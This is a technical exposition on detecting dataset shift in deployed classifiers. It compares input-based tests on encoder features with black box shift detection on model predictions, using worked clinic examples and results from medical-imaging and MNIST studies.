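A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and the distance between two such lists of numbers is a poor measure of how similar the pictures are. Moving a picture sideways by a few pixels changes most of the numbers but not what the picture shows. Texts also vary in length. Cobb and Van Looveren therefore consider it usually necessary to map complex inputs into a space where distances are meaningful before running a test. The function that does this is called an encoder.

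The features φ(x) of an input x are a function of x, as predictions are, so the identity from the previous section applies again: KL(X) = KL(φ(X)) + KL(X|φ(X)). A detector that compares features can measure only the first term. If a shift leaves the distribution of the features unchanged, no test on them can detect it, however large the batch. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such shifts are trivial to construct, but speculate that without an adversary they may be exceedingly unlikely. That may be true of shifts that leave the feature distribution exactly unchanged, but shifts that barely change it are common enough to matter. In the experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues, tests on features from encoders trained on labelled images failed to detect that the share of women in a set of chest X-rays had dropped from 44% to 25%.

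Encoders differ in what they keep, mostly because their makers built them for different purposes.

Principal components analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the source data vary most. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 of them, which covered about 80% of the variance in a set of small colour photographs. High variance is a poor guide to where a shift will show. If the inputs are normally distributed with variance λ along some direction, moving their mean by δ adds δ²/(2λ) to the KL divergence, so the same movement gives a stronger signal where the source varies less. Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, proves for two features that the component with the least variance is the most sensitive to change, and finds the same in simulations with more features. For example, if a new scanner prints a faint mark in a corner that used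 to be black, PCA will miss the mark because it discarded that corner, where the source data never varied.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input through a narrow layer and learns to rebuild the input from the compressed version. Training penalizes the error over all pixels, so the narrow layer tends to keep whatever affects many of them, such as overall brightness and large shapes. Losing a small detail adds little to the error, even if that detail is the only thing a doctor would look at.

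The deployed model's own features come from a layer just before its output. They need no extra computation because the model already produces them, and Almansour and Tonguz feed exactly these features to current monitoring tools. But the model learned them to separate the classes, and its training did not reward preserving any other information. Cobb and Van Looveren advise assuming that such features discard all information that did not help to tell the classes apart in the source, even though that information may help in the target.

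Self-supervised encoders learn without labels. In SimCLR, the method that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the network is trained on randomly altered copies of many pictures and learns to produce similar features for copies of the same picture and different features for copies of different pictures. Its features must therefore capture whatever distinguishes one image from another, even if it is irrelevant to a diagnosis. The encoder is probably less sensitive to shifts that resemble the alterations used in training. For example, if it has learned to match a picture with a recoloured copy, it disregards colour and may miss a scanner that changes only that. Self-supervised features were still the best at detecting subtle covariate shifts in their experiments, and an encoder trained only on everyday photographs sometimes did better than one trained on the right kind of medical image.

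Running the tests on raw inputs avoids having to choose an encoder and discards no information. But the signal is then mixed in with thousands of irrelevant numbers, and the MMD in particular loses power.

### What the tests measure under each shift

The table below shows the results of the tests on the four changes at the clinic, with the finding and the scanner as features. The MMD uses the simple matching kernel from above. The number of examples is how many an ideal domain classifier needs in its held-out sample to detect the change 80% of the time.

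| Change | Largest gap in one feature | Squared MMD | Best domain-classifier accuracy | Held-out examples needed | Accuracy of the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner B, 40% to 80% | 0.40 | 0.230 | 70% | about 37 | 89%, unchanged |
| Referrals, finding 17% to 34% | 0.17 | 0.030 | 58.5% | about 210 | falls to 80% |
| Outbreak, 10% to 30% ill | 0.14 | 0.020 | 57% | about 310 | falls to 87% |
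| Stricter guideline | 0 | 0 | 50% | no number is enough | falls to 84% |

An input-based detector responds to a covariate shift in proportion to how far the chosen features move, regardless of the deployed model's accuracy. The harmless change of scanners gives by far the strongest signal. The change in referrals gives a much weaker one, although it lowers the model's accuracy by nine points. Dropping the scanner from the features would reverse the order, since every value in the first row would then be zero or at chance level.

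Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, isolated this effect in two published chest X-ray models. Each model turns an image into 1,024 features, and a final linear layer turns these into 18 outputs. Because there are more features than outputs, the features can move in some directions without changing any output. Badea and colleagues moved the features in such a direction by three different amounts in each model. The outputs stayed the same to within about 4 parts in 100 trillion, but a detector based on 64 principal components of the features fired all six times. The shift was artificial, since no real scanner moves features only in such directions, but it shows that a detector can correctly flag a change that has no effect on the model's outputs.

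The two-class formula for label shift from the previous section also applies to features. When the share of ill patients rises by Δ, the feature distribution changes by Δ times the difference between the classes. The KS gap in each feature and the total variation distance are therefore Δ times their values between the classes, and the squared MMD is Δ² times its value between them. In the clinic, the squared MMD between ill and healthy patients is 0.51, and the squared MMD after a rise of 20 percentage points is 4% of that, or 0.020. If the encoder gives both classes the same features, all three measures are zero.

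### A large label shift that barely moves the inputs

Suppose a disease changes a scan only slightly. One feature of the scan is normally distributed with mean 0 in healthy patients and 0.4 in ill patients, and its standard deviation is 1 in both groups. An epidemic then raises the share of ill patients from 10% to 50%.

The feature's average rises by only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions lies halfway between their means and equals Φ(0.2) − Φ(−0.2) = 0.159, so the epidemic produces a gap of 0.4 × 0.159 = 0.063. A KS test on this one feature needs about 920 examples in each sample before a gap of that size crosses the threshold. The best possible domain classifier is right 53.2% of the time and needs about 1,540 held-out examples for 80% power.

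Checking ten diagnoses would work better. If one in ten patients is normally ill, an alarm set to go off at four or more ill patients out of ten has a 1.3% chance of a false alarm and an 83% chance of catching the epidemic. The epidemic shifts the distribution of labels by 0.511 nats but that of the feature by only 0.013. A slightly miscalibrated scanner whose brightness drift raised the feature by 0.16 in every patient would shift the feature's distribution by the same 0.013 nats.

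Real models combine many features, which helps the model more than the detector. Suppose 25 features independently carry the same faint trace. Together they put the classes two standard deviations apart, and a model that adds them up and sets its threshold midway classifies 84% of each class correctly. The epidemic raises the share of patients it flags from 23% to 50%, a change that about 50 patients from each period would usually reveal. Now suppose the detector runs a KS test on each of 1,000 features, including these 25. The gap in each informative feature is still 0.063, but after the Bonferroni correction, a gap that size crosses the test's threshold only with about 2,600 examples per sample. The detector becomes reliable with fewer, because chance can push the observed gap in any of the 25 over the threshold, but it still needs many hundreds. An MMD test has to find the same signal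 in distances that include noise from 975 irrelevant features.

### Alarms about harmless changes

The main objection to these detectors is that they fire when nothing is wrong with the model. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines four tabular datasets, including records of hospital readmissions and credit defaults, on which accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, its threshold for harm. All five standard detectors it compares, including MMD, separated old data from new with an AUROC of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some people might consider a loss just under 4.84 points harmful, but other cases are clearer. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of the circle around them and tested it on photographs from the other half. The detectors flagged the shift, but the classifier did just as well. Rabanser and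 colleagues also found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes lean slightly to the right in the training images, and a KS test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Koch and colleagues accept that a shift need not hurt performance, but argue that it at least invalidates the original performance claims. Those claims are averages over the patients in a validation study. Their own model detected 66% of the cases of eye disease that needed referral overall, but between 50% and 79% depending on the patients' ethnicity. If a hospital's mix of patients changes, nobody can know whether the 66% still applies there without checking. This matters most in regulated medicine, where approval rests on such figures. They propose that an alarm should prompt the manufacturer to investigate, and the manufacturer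 may well conclude that no correction is necessary.

A similar argument applies when labels do arrive. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) followed chest X-rays at a Canadian hospital system through the first wave of COVID-19. A detector that combined autoencoder features with the model's predictions detected the shift, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC over 14 findings hardly changed. Kore and colleagues don't take the steady average as proof of safety. A model may classify patients with a new disease as normal because it has no class for them. And if hospital staff label only a sample of images chosen to match last year's patients, the measured performance may no longer reflect how the model performs on this year's patients.

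The reply is weaker for expected changes that the validation study already covered, such as nightfall for the animal photograph classifier. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest letting the operator declare such a factor as context, so that the detector compares night pictures with what the reference sample suggests is normal at night. The detector can then ignore the darkness and still raise an alarm if the camera breaks.

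## Detectors that compare a model's predictions

An output-based detector tests the deployed model's predictions instead of its inputs. The standard one is black box shift detection (BBSD), which Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2018. "Black box" means the detector needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. For a model that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes, the test compares one predicted class per image instead of 784 pixels.

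### Predicted classes or predicted probabilities

The hard form of BBSD counts how often the model predicts each class in the reference sample and in the new batch. Rabanser and colleagues compare the counts with a chi-squared test. The counts go into a table with one row for the source, one for the target, and a column for each of the k classes. If nothing has changed, the expected count in a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of examples in the whole table. The test statistic is

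X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

summed over all cells. When nothing has changed, it follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose the clinic's model flagged 170 of 1,000 earlier patients and flags 205 of 1,000 new ones. The expected number of flags is 187.5 in each row, which gives X² = 4.02. The threshold for two classes at α = 0.05 is 3.84, so the detector only just fires.

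The soft form keeps the predicted probabilities and runs a KS test on the probability of each class, with a Bonferroni correction. It can detect changes that leave every predicted class the same, for example if the model's confidence in the patients it flags drops from 95% to 70%. Rabanser and colleagues found that it caught more shifts than the hard form at every batch size they tried. With only two classes, the probabilities sum to 1 and the two KS tests always give the same result, so a single test at the full α is enough.

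### Why a label shift shows in the predictions

Lipton and colleagues prove that the predictions keep their distribution exactly when the labels do, given three premises:

- Each class looks the same as before, so q(x|y) = p(x|y).
- Every class that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.
- The model's confusion matrix is invertible.

The confusion matrix C contains joint frequencies. The entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples that belong to class j and for which the model predicts class i. For the clinic, C is

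| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Not flagged | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Let ν and μ be the lists of prediction frequencies in the source and the target, and let w(y) = q(y)/p(y) be the ratio of new to old frequency for each class. The first premise gives q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y), as explained earlier, so

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) w(y)

The last step divides by p(y), which is possible only if the source contains every class that the target does. In matrix form, the equation is μ = Cw. In the source every ratio is 1, so ν = C**1**, where **1** is a list of ones. Subtracting gives

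μ − ν = C(w − **1**)

If the label distribution does not change, then w = **1**, the right side is zero, and the distribution of predictions does not change either. Conversely, if the distribution of predictions does not change, the left side is zero. An invertible matrix maps only the zero vector to zero, so w = **1** and the label distribution has not changed.

The same argument applies to the soft form, with average predicted probabilities in place of prediction frequencies. If the resulting "soft" confusion matrix is invertible, any label shift changes the average predicted probability of at least one class, so at least one of the KS tests compares two distributions that differ.

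### Recovering the new class mix

The equation μ = Cw can also be solved for the ratios:

w = C⁻¹μ

Lipton and colleagues call this black box shift estimation (BBSE). It needs no labels from the target, because C comes from labelled source data and μ comes from counting the model's predictions on target data. In the outbreak, the model flags 31% of patients, and the solution is w = 3 for illness and 0.78 for health. Multiplying these weights by the old frequencies of 10% and 90% gives the true new frequencies, 30% and 70%.

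The idea is older than machine learning. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a version of it in 1966. For two classes, it reduces to a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review:

q(ill) = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

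For the outbreak, this is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30.

In practice, C and μ are estimates from samples, and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors. The smallest singular value of C, written σ_min, limits how much. It is the smallest factor by which C stretches any vector. A change in the class ratios therefore changes the predictions by at least σ_min times its size, and an error in μ can grow by a factor of up to 1/σ_min on its way into w. With n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target examples, Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

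‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ_min²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where c is a constant. Their theorem calls σ_min the smallest eigenvalue, but the proof uses the smallest singular value.

If the model cannot tell two classes apart, σ_min is zero and the bound is infinite. For a perfect classifier, σ_min equals the source frequency of the rarest class, and no classifier can exceed that. The clinic's model reaches 0.077 out of a possible 0.1. When only 0.1% of source patients have a disease, σ_min is at most 0.001. This low limit partly reflects the fact that a small error in the group's new share is a large error in the ratio of that share to the old one. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise anyone who can choose the training examples to include equal numbers from each class. They also suggest picking the model with the largest σ_min, which can be computed without target labels.

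Edwards and colleagues give an example in which errors in C matter more than errors in μ. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because it was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. To estimate a class mix, an operator therefore needs plenty of labelled source data as well as a large batch.

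Maximum likelihood estimation uses the same data to find the class mix that best explains the predicted probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that its mean squared error can be 2 to 10 times lower than that of BBSE, and attributes the gap to BBSE's confusion matrix, which ignores how confident the model is in each prediction. However, maximum likelihood needs well-calibrated probabilities, while BBSE works even with a biased or badly calibrated model.

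### When the confusion matrix is not invertible

If the clinic's model flagged nobody, it would be right about 90% of patients, slightly more than the real model's 89%, but the first row of its confusion matrix would be zero and no outbreak could change its predictions. A detector can also miss a shift when the model predicts every class. If the model gives the same mix of predictions for viral and bacterial pneumonia, the detector can't tell when one replaces the other.

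Lipton and colleagues write that the matrix is invertible in the typical case, where the model predicts each class more often for true members of that class than for members of any other. With two or three classes this condition is indeed enough, but with four it is not. Here is a weak classifier that meets it:

| True class | Predicts A | Predicts B | Predicts C | Predicts D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
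| A | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| D | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

An equal mix of A and B produces predictions of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and so does an equal mix of C and D. If A and B each fell from 40% of cases to 10%, while C and D each rose from 10% to 40%, these percentages would not change. An operator should therefore compute σ_min rather than rely on the rule of thumb.

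The soft form may help when the model rarely or never predicts some class but still gives it a higher probability when it is the right answer. One can also merge the classes that the model confuses, which loses their separate estimates but still allows estimates for the rest. Neither helps if the inputs are ambiguous. In *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, Lecestre (2025) states the general condition that the input distributions of the classes must be linearly independent, since otherwise more than one class mix fits the same data. The clinic's hypothetical third group violates this condition because its scans look exactly like an equal mix of ill and healthy patients' scans.

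### When the target contains a new class

Suppose a new disease appears and accounts for 20% of the clinic's patients, while the other 80% have the same mix of ill and healthy as before. If 17% of patients with the new disease show the finding, the model still flags 17% of all patients, so BBSD has no change to detect. If half of them show it, the model flags 23.6%. BBSD can detect that increase, but it then estimates the illness rate at 19%, which matches neither the 8% of patients with the old illness nor the 28% with either disease. The confusion matrix has no column for the new disease, so the formula attributes flags on those patients to the old classes. A class that disappears from the target causes no such problem, because it gets a ratio of zero.

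*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies when unlabelled data can reveal the new class proportions even though a new class has appeared. This requires a region of inputs where the new class never occurs and the old classes can still be told apart, and even that is not always enough. It is enough that the new class shares no inputs with the old classes and that the old classes can be told apart. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) objects that conditions of this kind are hard to enforce in practice. For example, the old data cannot show what an unknown disease looks like.

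### When the classes change their appearance

If p(x|y) changes, the equivalence fails in both directions. Suppose a software update on the scanners makes the finding appear in 15% of healthy patients instead of 10%. The illness rate is still 10%, but the model now flags 21.5% of patients, which raises the estimated illness rate to 16%. Conversely, illness might rise to 15% because of a new strain that produces the finding in only 57% of ill patients. The model would still flag 17% of patients, so the detector would miss the outbreak.

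The change in referrals, a covariate shift, also alters p(x|y). BBSE estimates an illness rate of 34% from the resulting flag rate of 34%, but the true rate is 17.6%. Lipton and colleagues call their correction one of the first things to try even when the label shift assumption fails, but here it would distort probabilities that were still correct.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain that such errors can be large because an estimator that assumes fixed class appearances amplifies every change in the model's scores and can push an estimate to 0 or 100%. In the two-class formula, the amplification comes from dividing by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The scanner update causes an error of 6.4 percentage points with the clinic's model. With a weaker model whose rates are 60% and 30%, the same five-point rise in false positives would cause an error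 of 15 points.

How plausible the label shift assumption is depends on how the data arise. Wu and Resnick contrast two questions about online product reviews. The first is whether the reviewer recommends the product. Reviewers form that opinion before writing and it shapes their words, so reviews by satisfied customers may well look the same even when the share of satisfied customers changes. The second is whether other people find the review helpful, which they judge from the text, so covariate shift suits it better. Diagnosis resembles the first question because diseases cause symptoms, but Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that the assumption can fail even there. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed along with treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself.

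Small violations need not ruin an estimate. Lecestre proves that if a small share of the target data comes from another distribution, the extra error of the maximum likelihood estimate depends on the size of that share and not on what those examples look like. This is reassuring when a few scans are corrupted, but not when a scanner update affects all of them.

### How many patients it takes to notice an outbreak

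Applied to flags, the two-class formula for label shift becomes

change in flags = change in illness × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the model's true-positive and false-positive rates.

If illness at the clinic rises from 10% to 15%, flags rise by 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 percentage points, from 17% to 20.5%. The number of patients needed to notice a change from a known rate p₀ to a new rate p₁ is about

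N = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

for a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. This formula comes from NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook. For flags it gives about 945 patients. If the clinic could see the true diagnoses, a rise from 10% to 15% would take only about 316. The handbook's optional continuity correction raises these figures to about 974 and 336.

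Detecting the shift with predictions therefore takes about three times as many patients as detecting it with labels. Shrinking the difference to 70% of its size doubles the number of patients needed, because that number grows with the inverse square of the difference. The rest of the increase comes from the flag rate, which is near 20% and fluctuates more from batch to batch than an illness rate near 10%.

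The formula assumes the old flag rate is known exactly, so its figures are somewhat optimistic. With a reference sample of 10,000 patients, the detector needs about 1,050 new patients instead of 945. If the reference sample is only as large as the new batch, it needs about 1,950 patients in each.

For other models, the same rise in illness gives these numbers:

| Model | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy before the rise | Flags before and after | New patients needed |
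|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True diagnoses | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% to 15% | about 316 |
| Clinic's model | 80% | 10% | 89% | 17% to 20.5% | about 945 |
| Cautious model | 40% | 2% | 92% | 5.8% to 7.7% | about 1,290 |
| Weak model | 60% | 30% | 69% | 33% to 34.5% | about 7,760 |
| Model that flags nobody | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% to 0% | no number is enough |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model works as a detector. The cautious model is more accurate than the clinic's, but it needs a third more patients to detect the outbreak because it misses most of the people who are ill. A model that is always wrong, with a true-positive rate of 0% and a false-positive rate of 100%, would detect the outbreak just as well as the true diagnoses do.

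### The 2018 experiment on handwritten digits

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSD on MNIST. They split the training images at random into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each, then created a label shift by removing a fraction δ of the fives from the training and validation sets only. They trained a small neural network for five passes over the training set and used a KS test to compare its predictions on the validation and test sets. For comparison, they ran the B-test, a faster relative of the MMD test, on the raw images. They also ran an oracle test on the true labels, which an operator without labels could not run.

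With δ = 0, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when nothing has changed, so the false-alarm rate matches any chosen α. With half the fives removed, BBSD had more power than the kernel test and almost as much as the oracle. BBSD's power also grew as the network was trained longer. At δ = 0.8, a network trained for one pass gave a much weaker detector than one trained for five, and the less-trained network's confusion matrix had a smaller σ_min, as expected from the theory.

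The experiment supports the theory, but under favorable conditions. Removing fives at random guarantees that the remaining digits of each class look the same as before, and even a small network learns to tell digits apart, which keeps the confusion matrix far from singular. The shift was also large. Removing half the fives lowers their share of MNIST from about 9% to 4.7%, a difference that about 230 labels would reveal by the formula above. The kernel test was run on 784 raw pixels, and tests of this type lose power with that many inputs. Its worse performance shows that a trained classifier's predictions summarize a digit better than raw pixels do, but not that they are better than other learned features.

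Using a KS test on predicted classes does not carry over well to other problems, because the test requires values in a meaningful order and classes rarely have one. Renumbering the classes could change the result. The chi-squared test that Rabanser and colleagues used for predicted classes avoids this problem.

### Unchanged predictions prove nothing about other shifts

Without the premises about label shift, only one direction of the result survives. Predictions are a fixed function of the inputs, so

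p(x, y) = q(x, y) ⇒ p(x) = q(x) ⇒ p(ŷ) = q(ŷ)

If the distribution of the model's predictions has changed, the distribution of its inputs must have changed too. Apart from false alarms, BBSD therefore fires only when the inputs have changed, and it can catch covariate shifts as well as label shifts. But the inputs can also change without changing the distribution of predictions. The model may predict each class as often as before even though the inputs it assigns to that class are entirely different.

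The simplest example is the change of scanners, which the clinic's model ignores. Shifts in features that the model does use can also cancel out. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that adds two independent inputs, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the two swap ranges, each input takes values it never had before, but their sum has the same distribution. A test on the predictions would therefore never detect the swap, although any test on either input would detect it within a few examples.

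Both of these shifts leave the model as accurate as before, but a shift that BBSD cannot detect may do harm. Suppose the illness rate among the clinic's flagged patients depends on age, which the model ignores. Half of the flagged patients are under 50, and 30% of that younger half are ill, compared with 64% of the older half. If the clinic begins to see only patients under 50, and the finding is as common among them as it was overall, the model still flags 17% of patients, so BBSD detects no change. This is a covariate shift, because the probability of illness for a given finding and age hasn't changed. But only 30% of flagged patients are now ill instead of 47%, and accuracy falls from 89% to 86%, assuming that age makes no difference among unflagged patients. An input-based detector with age among its features would easily catch the change.

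In practice, a classifier's predictions can stay almost the same under covariate shift. When Roschewitz and colleagues varied the share of women in sets of chest X-rays, BBSD applied to a pneumonia model's predictions detected fewer than 5% of the shifts, no more than a test at α = 0.05 would flag by chance.

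## Experiments that set both kinds of detector against both kinds of shift

In theory, output-based detectors should do best on label shifts, and input-based detectors on changes that don't affect the classifier's output. Researchers test this by changing the test set of a labelled dataset in a known way and counting how often each detector raises an alarm. Most results agree with the theory, although in the best-known comparison, output-based detectors seem at first to do better on almost every kind of shift.

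### Distorted digits and photographs

Rabanser and colleagues made ten kinds of change to test images from the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Three added random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100. Three rotated, moved and enlarged the images by small, medium or large amounts. One used adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err. One was a pure label shift that removed some or all of the images in class 0. The last two combined a medium distortion with a new class mix. They applied each change at three strengths, for example to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 test images.

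Soft BBSD, which runs a KS test on each class's predicted probability, had the highest overall detection rate at every batch size from 20 up. With 1,000 images, it caught 70% of the shifts. MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder with random weights came second at 61%, followed by KS tests on raw pixels at 54%, the domain classifier at 51% and hard BBSD at 46%. MMD on the same predicted probabilities that soft BBSD uses caught only 50%, so the choice of test mattered as much as the choice of features. With 10,000 images, soft BBSD's lead over KS tests on the untrained autoencoder's features shrank to 79% against 77%.

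Here are the rates for the two leading detectors with 1,000 images:

| Change to the test images | Soft BBSD | MMD on autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 partly or wholly removed | 40% | 30% |
| Small noise | 10% | 7% |
| Medium noise | 23% | 30% |
| Large noise | 87% | 100% |
| Small rotation, movement and zoom | 70% | 63% |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 90% | 70% |
| Large rotation, movement and zoom | 97% | 87% |
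| Adversarial examples | 83% | 40% |
| Medium distortion, class 0 partly or wholly removed | 100% | 87% |
| Medium distortion, only class 0 left | 100% | 100% |

A detector designed for label shift caught only 40% of the pure label shifts, and only 70% with 10,000 images, because some of the shifts were so small. Removing a tenth of class 0 lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%. By the sample-size formula used for the clinic, someone who could read every true label would still need about 8,300 images to notice this drop four times in five. Detecting the loss of half the class would take about 270 labels, and of the whole class about 35. With 1,000 images, any detector therefore had little chance of catching the smallest shifts, which made up a third of the label-shift runs.

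The table therefore doesn't show whether label shifts are harder to detect than covariate shifts. The label distribution moves by 0.0005 nats when a tenth of class 0 is removed and by 2.3 nats when only class 0 is left, and nobody scaled the noise or the rotations to match either figure. Comparing the two detectors within a row is fairer, since both were tested on the same shift, but each rate comes from only 30 runs (two datasets, three strengths and five random splits). The gap between 40% and 30% is 12 alarms against 9, which could easily be chance. The gap for adversarial examples, 25 alarms against 12, is much harder to explain by chance.

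In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated some of the input-based tests and came within 3 to 5 percentage points of the original detection rates on average. They also reported results for the two datasets separately. With 1,000 images, MMD on raw pixels caught 60% of the class removals among digits but 27% among photographs. KS tests caught at most 27% and 13%, respectively. Removing a class changes the raw pixels more among digits because digits differ more consistently from class to class than photographs of animals and vehicles do.

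Noise reversed the order of the two tests. When it affected every image, the median p-value of the pixel-by-pixel KS tests fell below 0.05 with 50 images, while MMD needed 1,000. So input-based detectors can have different strengths. Neither test was much use against adversarial photographs, where the KS tests caught none and MMD caught 7%. Adversarial alterations change each pixel only slightly but are designed to change the classifier's output.

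### Changes in patients and scanners

Roschewitz and colleagues simulated shifts that could occur in a hospital. They used two collections of chest X-rays with models that detect pneumonia, one of mammograms with a model that sorts breast density into four classes, and one of retinal photographs with a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They produced label shifts by resampling the test images to make some classes more or less common. They produced covariate shifts by changing the share of women, the mix of scanners or, for the retinal photographs, the mix of the three source datasets. They repeated each test on 200 random batches.

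The output-based detector was soft BBSD, and the input-based detectors ran MMD on 32 principal components of an encoder's features. On label shifts, soft BBSD clearly beat every input-based detector. Even with 1,000 test images, the input-based detectors caught fewer than half of these shifts, averaged over the datasets.

On covariate shifts, the ranking reversed and input-based detectors did better. The output-based detector missed nearly all the changes in the share of women among chest X-rays. With 250 mammography exams of four images each, it caught about 25% of the scanner changes, while input-based detectors caught at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

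The choice of encoder mattered most for subtle changes. With 250 X-rays, the two self-supervised encoders, one trained on everyday photographs and one on medical images of the relevant kind, caught an average of 85% of the changes in the share of women, and they caught all of them with 1,000. Encoders trained on labelled images did worse. On retinal photographs, the self-supervised encoders did not differ significantly in performance, even though one was a large public model trained specifically on retinal images. A hospital may therefore not need to train its own encoder, because a general one from the internet, trained without labels, could be good enough.

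### Why the output-based detector did so well on distortions

The same detector did better in both studies when the class mix changed, but their results on covariate shift seem to contradict each other. Soft BBSD caught 90% of the medium distortions of digits and photographs, more than the best MMD test did, but almost none of the changes in the patients' sex ratio. The results differ because these changes affect the classifier differently. A network trained on upright digits gives different probabilities when the digits are rotated by up to 40 degrees. A pneumonia model's probabilities should change little when more of the patients are women, unless women have pneumonia more or less often or the model handles their X-rays differently.

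Badea and colleagues measured how much of a distortion's effect reaches a classifier's outputs. They applied 30 changes, such as blur, noise, rotation and altered brightness, to chest X-rays and traced the effects through the two models described earlier. Only movement along five directions in the space of 1,024 features can alter the five outputs they studied. If the features moved in random directions, about 0.5% of the squared movement would fall along those five. For a typical distortion, the share was about 13%, roughly 26 times as much.

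Distortions thus push the features strongly towards directions that the classifier uses, which helps to explain why output-based detectors catch so many of them. But the other 87% of the movement doesn't affect the outputs, so only an input-based detector can detect it. With batches of 200 images, MMD on the features caught 97% of the distortions, while MMD on the outputs caught 52%. When Badea and colleagues moved the features only in directions that no output depends on, MMD on the features detected the shift all six times, as described earlier, and MMD on the outputs never did.

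Their follow-up with two smaller networks found the opposite weakness. They raised all five outputs by the same amount, using the smallest change in the features that would do it. The output-based test detected all four medium and large changes, while the feature-based test detected none of the six. The full features contain all the evidence that the outputs do, but a test that compresses them into 64 components can miss a small change among larger, irrelevant ones.

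Two other differences between the studies probably widened the gap. Rabanser and colleagues had no self-supervised encoder, so their input-based detectors were weaker than the best ones Roschewitz and colleagues tried. They also found KS tests much better than MMD for comparing predicted probabilities. Badea and colleagues used MMD on the outputs, so their 52% may be lower than an output-based detector could achieve.

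The number of things a model predicts may matter as well. Kore and colleagues increased the share of various patient groups in batches of 4,000 chest X-rays and found BBSD nearly as sensitive as a test that combined it with autoencoder features. Their model predicts 14 findings, which together depend on much more of the image than a single probability of pneumonia does. That could be why a change in patients' ages affected its outputs, although Kore and colleagues did not test this.

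The results from Kore and colleagues also show why unequal shifts need to be compared with care. The combined test detected a shift when 5% of a batch was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but with patients over 65 it took a replacement of 30%. This difference may partly reflect how common each group already was. The younger group made up only 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled its share, to about 11%. The older group already made up 62%, and the 30% replacement raised its share to about 73%. Rarity can't be the full explanation, though, because Kore and colleagues found that it did not hold for inpatients and outpatients.

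Anyone choosing a detector should therefore be careful about which changes the trial includes. Subasri and colleagues chose MMD applied to a classifier's outputs for their hospital records after benchmarking several combinations on added noise and swapped features. Such changes often disturb a classifier, so testing on them reveals much less about how the detector would respond to a change in the patients or equipment that does not affect the predictions.

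### A domain classifier with enough training data

Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal photographs to compare a domain classifier, soft BBSD and MMD with a learned kernel. The deployed model graded diabetic eye disease. The researchers produced covariate shifts by restricting the target data to one subset, such as women, patients of one ethnicity, patients with other eye diseases, or lower-quality pictures.

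The domain classifier did best overall. All three detectors did equally well on the shift towards patients with other eye diseases, which could plausibly affect the grading model's predictions. Only the domain classifier detected a shift to women alone, which it did 79% of the time after training on 30,000 images. It was also the only one to detect a shift to Latin American patients alone, a relatively small change because they already made up 69% of the training data.

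MMD did worse than BBSD on some of these shifts, most clearly on image quality. This MMD test differed from the one that did so well for Roschewitz and colleagues. Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to supply the kernel, and had to shrink the pictures from 512 to 96 pixels across to fit the calculation into memory. The smaller size explains only part of the poor result. With 200 test images of lower quality, the domain classifier's detection rate was 96% at full size and 66% on the small pictures, while the learned kernel's was 15%. Koch and colleagues suspect that the kernel is harder to train, since engineers have far more experience with ordinary classifiers.

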